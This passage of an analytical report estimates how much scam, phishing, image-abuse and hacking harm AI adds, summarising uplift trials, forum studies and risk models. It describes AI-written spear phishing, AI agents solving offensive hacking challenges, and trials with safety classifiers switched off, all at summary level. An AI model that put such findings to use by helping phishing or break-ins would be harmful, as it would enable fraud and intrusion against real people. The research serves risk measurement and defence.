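A rough calculation for the UK suggests that victims not reporting could explain much of the gap between survey estimates and report counts. Suppose one in 1,000 of the country's roughly 14 million under-18s became a victim in 2025, a fortieth of the highest rate UNICEF reports. That would be 14,000 victims, and the 397 Report Remove reports would cover fewer than 3% of them, even if every report involved AI and a different child. The true share could be higher or lower, because nobody has asked a representative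 sample of British children whether this happened to them and whether they told the helpline.

All the sources show an increase, but they differ on its size. From 2024 to 2025, it was 14% in IWF's files, 154% in its reports and 22-fold in NCMEC's AI-related reports. Each series could exaggerate growth for a different reason, such as a new company starting to report or analysts searching in new places. The two most recent increases are closer in size, at 2.8-fold for images that IWF's analysts found and 2.1-fold for children's reports of suspected fakes. These are stronger evidence because the first depends mainly on analysts and the second on victims. However, the image count may include some of the children's reports, and publicity about Grok in January 2026 could have affected both.

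## How much of the harm would have happened without AI

Even a perfect count of the scams, images or break-ins that involved AI would not show how many of them AI caused. Some offenders use AI in place of another tool and do as much damage as before. Others use it to commit the same crime faster, so they can commit it more often. A few attempt crimes they couldn't commit before.

The amount of harm AI adds can vary within one workplace. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from romance-scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. All 34 who were asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers who once pasted replies from a script now have the chatbot draft them, which may change little. In some pilot schemes, one worker uses it to answer several victims at once. It also translates,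 so staff can court victims in languages they don't speak. But the compounds were already robbing people before chatbots became their main writing tool in 2024.

### The attributable fraction

The total harm from a type of crime is the product of three factors:

harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

AI can change the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the loss per success. Offenders can make more attempts when messages cost less to produce, and better messages succeed more often. AI could raise or lower the loss per success, because it may help an offender reach a richer target or make it worthwhile to rob people who have little.

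Epidemiologists use the attributable fraction to estimate how much of a disease a given cause is responsible for. Let RR, the risk ratio, be the risk of harm with AI divided by the risk without it. Then:

AI-caused share of all cases = share of cases involving AI × (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 12 of every 100 successful scams involve AI, in line with Gallup's 12%. If AI makes an attempt 1.2 times as likely to succeed (RR = 1.2), ten of the 12 would have succeeded anyway, so AI caused two, or 2% of all successful scams. If RR is 4.5, fewer than three would have succeeded anyway, and AI caused about 9%. The share AI caused can't exceed 12%, however large RR is.

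A ratio measured per attempt doesn't include any growth in the number of attempts, as the invented scam example showed. To include that growth, an analyst has to multiply RR by the ratio of attempts with AI to attempts without it. The table shows this calculation for a 12% share.

| RR per attempt | Same number of attempts | Twice as many | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 6% | 10.8% |
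| 1.2 | 2% | 7% | 11% |
| 4.5 | 9.3% | 10.7% | 11.7% |

If AI multiplies attempts by ten, it hardly matters whether each one works better. Yet most experiments measure only success per attempt.

The 12% is uncertain, with a corrected range of 5% to 28%. Across that range, and with an RR between 1.2 and 4.5, the AI-caused share could be from just under 1% to about 22%, before allowing for extra attempts.

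The formula also assumes that AI has no effect on the other 88 scams. If news about cloned voices makes people hang up on human impersonators too, AI prevents some scams that would not have used it.

Finally, RR has to compare the same offenders with and without AI. Comparing gangs that use AI with gangs that don't would attribute to AI the effects of anything else the first group does better. Experiments avoid this by assigning AI at random, but researchers still have to choose what the control group gets instead.

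### Phishing trials

The RR of 4.5 comes from a small phishing trial. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 people. Of those who got ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, 54% for emails by human experts, and 56% for emails the AI produced with a person's help.

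AI phishing was 4.5 times as effective as ordinary phishing and no more effective than an expert's. The first ratio applies to a criminal who would otherwise send bulk mail, and the second to one who would otherwise research each target by hand. The 4.5 is also imprecise. If the groups were about equal in size, only about three people clicked on the ordinary emails, and the 95% range for the ratio is about 1.5 to 14.

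AI had done worse a year earlier. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 19–28% for generic emails and 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of persuasion rules. The 2024 trial came out in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). The click rates are the same, so the 2026 paper isn't a test of 2026 models.

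A much larger later study shows how much the answer depends on the comparison. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. For 3,310 of them, freely available models searched the web for the person's email address, wrote a profile and then wrote a personal email. Others got a generic email written by AI or by a person, and 100 got a personal email from a researcher experienced in phishing.

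| Trial | Compared with | Clicks, AI | Clicks, comparison | RR | AI-caused share if 12% of scams involve AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary phishing | 54% | 12% | 4.5 | 9.3% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Human experts | 54% | 54% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic human email, all recipients | 10.4% | 4.1% | 2.5 | 7.2% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic human email, recipients with public information | 10.4% | 4.9% | 2.1 | 6.3% |
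| Czybik and colleagues | Personal email by a researcher | 10.4% | 24.2% | 0.43 | Below zero |

The paper's 10.0% AI rate is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. The fourth row is a fairer comparison than the third because personal emails went only to staff with information about them online, while most generic emails went to staff without any, who clicked less. Only about 300 people with public information received the generic human email, so the 4.9% is a rough estimate.

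The RR in the last row is well below 1, so fewer people would click if AI replaced a skilled writer one email at a time. But the AI's 3,310 emails got 330 clicks in total, nearly 14 times the 24 clicks from the researcher's 100 emails. The AI emails cost about three cents each. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, and at that pace would have needed about 386 hours to write all 3,310.

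These rates may not apply to phishing by criminals. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered every rate, and it had set its spam filter to let the messages through. Several more steps also have to follow a click before it leads to a loss.

### A week of texting with a scammer

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI can build trust over a longer period. For seven days, 22 volunteers each texted with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent that made typing errors and delayed its replies. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18%, a risk ratio of about 2.5.

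The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and are desperate, so they would probably do better. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, which some volunteers may not have wanted. Only about ten people complied in one case and four in the other, so a few different choices would have changed the ratio a great deal.

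Installing a free app is also much easier than handing over one's savings. In the compounds, low-level workers win a victim's trust, then hand the victim to senior staff. In one division of about 300 people, 87% worked on building trust. If the senior staff were already fully occupied, AI could replace most of these workers without increasing the number of victims, though it might let the senior staff choose richer ones.

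Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as AI gets cheaper and police raid more compounds. The gangs would then benefit partly through lower costs and fewer arrests, which an RR per victim doesn't measure.

### Novices in a laboratory

Experiments on biology and hacking test whether AI lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that mimic the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models of summer 2025 with the safety classifiers switched off.

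In the AI group, 5.2% (four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. Because so few people finished, the RR of 0.79 has a wide 95% interval, from 0.24 to 2.62. Partial progress is more informative. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and a model that pools the tasks gives an RR of 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for the AI models tested, but it can't distinguish no effect from a doubling.

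The effect looks much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The tasks came from tests that researchers use to rate AI models, so a participant could do well by passing on a model's good answer. Participants in the laboratory study had to carry out the work by hand. Both groups in that study rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong.

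The control groups in both studies could search the web, which is the right comparison for a would-be offender working alone. Neither study shows how much AI helps a trained biologist, or how many people would try to cause harm.

### Novices and testers on a network

The cyber trials went out of date within months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study for Britain's AI Security Institute, tested 157 people on hacking challenges, half of them with AI, between September 2025 and January 2026. Most differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder challenges. On the easiest one, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and five points among technical users.

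Those figures can't be used in the formula without the underlying completion rates. A rise of 18 percentage points could be from 2% to 20%, an RR of 10, or from 60% to 78%, an RR of 1.3. AI helped novices most with the first questions of each challenge, which suggests that it helped them start more than it helped them finish. Refusals also slowed people down, and half of those with AI met at least one.

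In April 2026 RAND repeated the challenges with Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, in place of human contestants (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The researchers gave it simple instructions that needed no knowledge of hacking, and it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A novice's chance of solving the hardest challenges therefore went from almost nothing to near certainty. An RR would be enormous, but it would be of little use for estimating crime without knowing how many novices want to break into networks. The target systems also had nobody defending them.

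Smaller gains from AI may also add to harm. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attacks, and those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. That extra progress causes harm only if it leads to a completed attack.

AI has also helped people who already know how to break into computer systems. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing (authorised hacking of a client's systems) and gave one person in each pair an AI agent. After eight hours, 13 of the 20 people with AI had found weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without. Those with AI were 4.3 times as likely to find such weaknesses, with a rough 95% range of 1.5 to 13.

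In a single run, the same agent working alone found 22 weaknesses, more than the average person with or without AI, but it never got into the internal network. Someone without AI had the best individual score, so the most skilled attackers may gain less from AI than others do, though one person is weak evidence for that. A real intruder would also have to avoid detection and find a way to profit from getting in.

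### Crime figures before and after ChatGPT

If AI caused a lot of crime, it might show in the totals. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for a change after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. They used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before an event and another after it:

expected count = starting level + trend × weeks + jump + change in trend × weeks since release

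The model's jump and change in trend apply only after the release. Luu and Samuel fitted the model to reports of internet addresses involved in malicious activity and reports of cryptocurrency scams, up to October 2023. The weekly number of reported addresses jumped by 1.12 million, about 24% above its earlier trend. Weekly scam reports jumped by about 722, roughly 75% above their earlier trend.

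The timing is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused the jump in reports of malicious addresses. Criminals needed time to learn what ChatGPT could do, so its effect should have built up gradually. Instead, the reports jumped, and then their trend fell by 16,670 a week. Luu and Samuel call this fall trivial, but over the roughly 47 weeks they observed, it would cancel about 70% of the jump. The fall was not statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with a jump that lasted.

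The study has no control series, such as a crime that ChatGPT couldn't help with, so the model counts the effects of anything else that happened around that date as ChatGPT's, including the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX the same month. Luu and Samuel adjusted for the price of Bitcoin and for the similarity of neighbouring weeks. The jump in scam reports was still significant, but it could have been from 58 to 1,342 a week, and they advise caution in drawing causal conclusions. Both series also count reports, which can rise when more people use the reporting sites.

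### What criminals discuss

Discussions on criminal forums show more directly how AI changes offenders' work. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts and found 97,895 discussions started between November 2022 and December 2025 that might concern AI. They read about 3,200 of them closely.

They found that AI mostly replaced older tools. People who already knew how to program asked a chatbot instead of copying code from a website or checking a reference sheet. Beginners got little from AI, because they could already download scripts that others had written. There was plenty of interest in "dark" chatbots sold for crime but very little discussion of whether they worked.

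AI made more difference in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which were already highly automated. Even there, more output didn't always mean more income. Owners of spam websites complained of losing visitors to Google's AI summaries, and some used AI to produce more pages in response. In the formula's terms, attempts rose while the return on each fell. Romance scammers said victims had become warier and that some lonely people now preferred to talk to chatbots.

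These forums attract small-time offenders. Professional gangs and governments don't plan there, and anyone with a profitable new method has a reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that more professional groups seem to be behind deepfake fraud against companies, and their data hardly cover those groups. The main sample also predates the agents that RAND tested in April 2026. In a later sample, discussions mentioning Claude rose rapidly in early 2026, but these mentions don't show that anyone used Claude to commit a crime.

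Providers' records are consistent with this, since nearly all the malware techniques that Verizon's analysts found in Anthropic's data were already well known. A known technique can still cause new harm if AI lets far more people use it.

### Risk models built on expert judgement

Where nobody has measured a factor, researchers can ask experts to estimate it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, uses this approach to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The researchers first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI, then asked how it would change given an AI system's scores on two hacking tests. They combined the estimates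 by random draws, as in the food poisoning studies.

Modeled risk is higher with the AI available at the time in seven of the nine scenarios. All four factors contribute, and none dominates. This supports counting attempts as well as success rates, but the result is based on opinion rather than observed crime.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects for only one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other scenarios, language models stood in for the experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. The models' estimates were close to the humans' for the chance of success but often lower for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage. The human experts also disagreed most about those three quantities, which controlled trials leave out. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

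### Large or small uplift

The case for large uplift rests on AI's low cost and rapid improvement. In about a year, AI went from writing worse phishing emails than skilled people to matching them, and it can now write thousands for the price of a few hours' work. Agents that anyone can install solve hacking challenges that people using chatbots could not solve a few months earlier. On this view, the laboratory and RAND trials tested old models, and the need for skill and labour had kept the number of attacks down.

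People who expect AI to add little harm think other factors limit how much criminals can do. Hughes and colleagues describe the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to growth. If they are right, a gang that fools twice as many people won't necessarily collect twice as much. Ready-made scripts and trafficked workers were also cheap before AI. Phishing's share of the breaches Verizon studied did not rise, although phishing emails are among the things AI writes best.

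For harm up to the end of 2025, the evidence better supports a small uplift from AI, at least among ordinary cybercriminals. They mostly used AI for things they could already do, and the one before-and-after study is too weak to show otherwise. Mass personalised fraud is the most likely exception, because AI removes the labour that limited the number of attempts. The evidence for 2026 is less clear. The experiments since April show much larger effects on technical skill, but there has been little time for those effects to appear in crime data.

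Hughes and colleagues would expect to see guides or a market for such services on the forums if criminals were using AI agents to run servers, manage networks of hijacked computers or cash out. They found neither, so if a busy market appeared, it would be strong evidence against the view that AI helps criminals only a little. So would a rise in fraud losses concentrated in the languages and types of scam where AI saves the most work.

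If cheap agents remain widely available for a year or two and break-ins by unskilled attackers do not increase, that would be a reason to doubt that AI gives attackers large uplift. A flat total of successful attacks would be weaker evidence unless the number of attempts also stayed flat, because defenders have the same agents and may be stopping the extra attempts.
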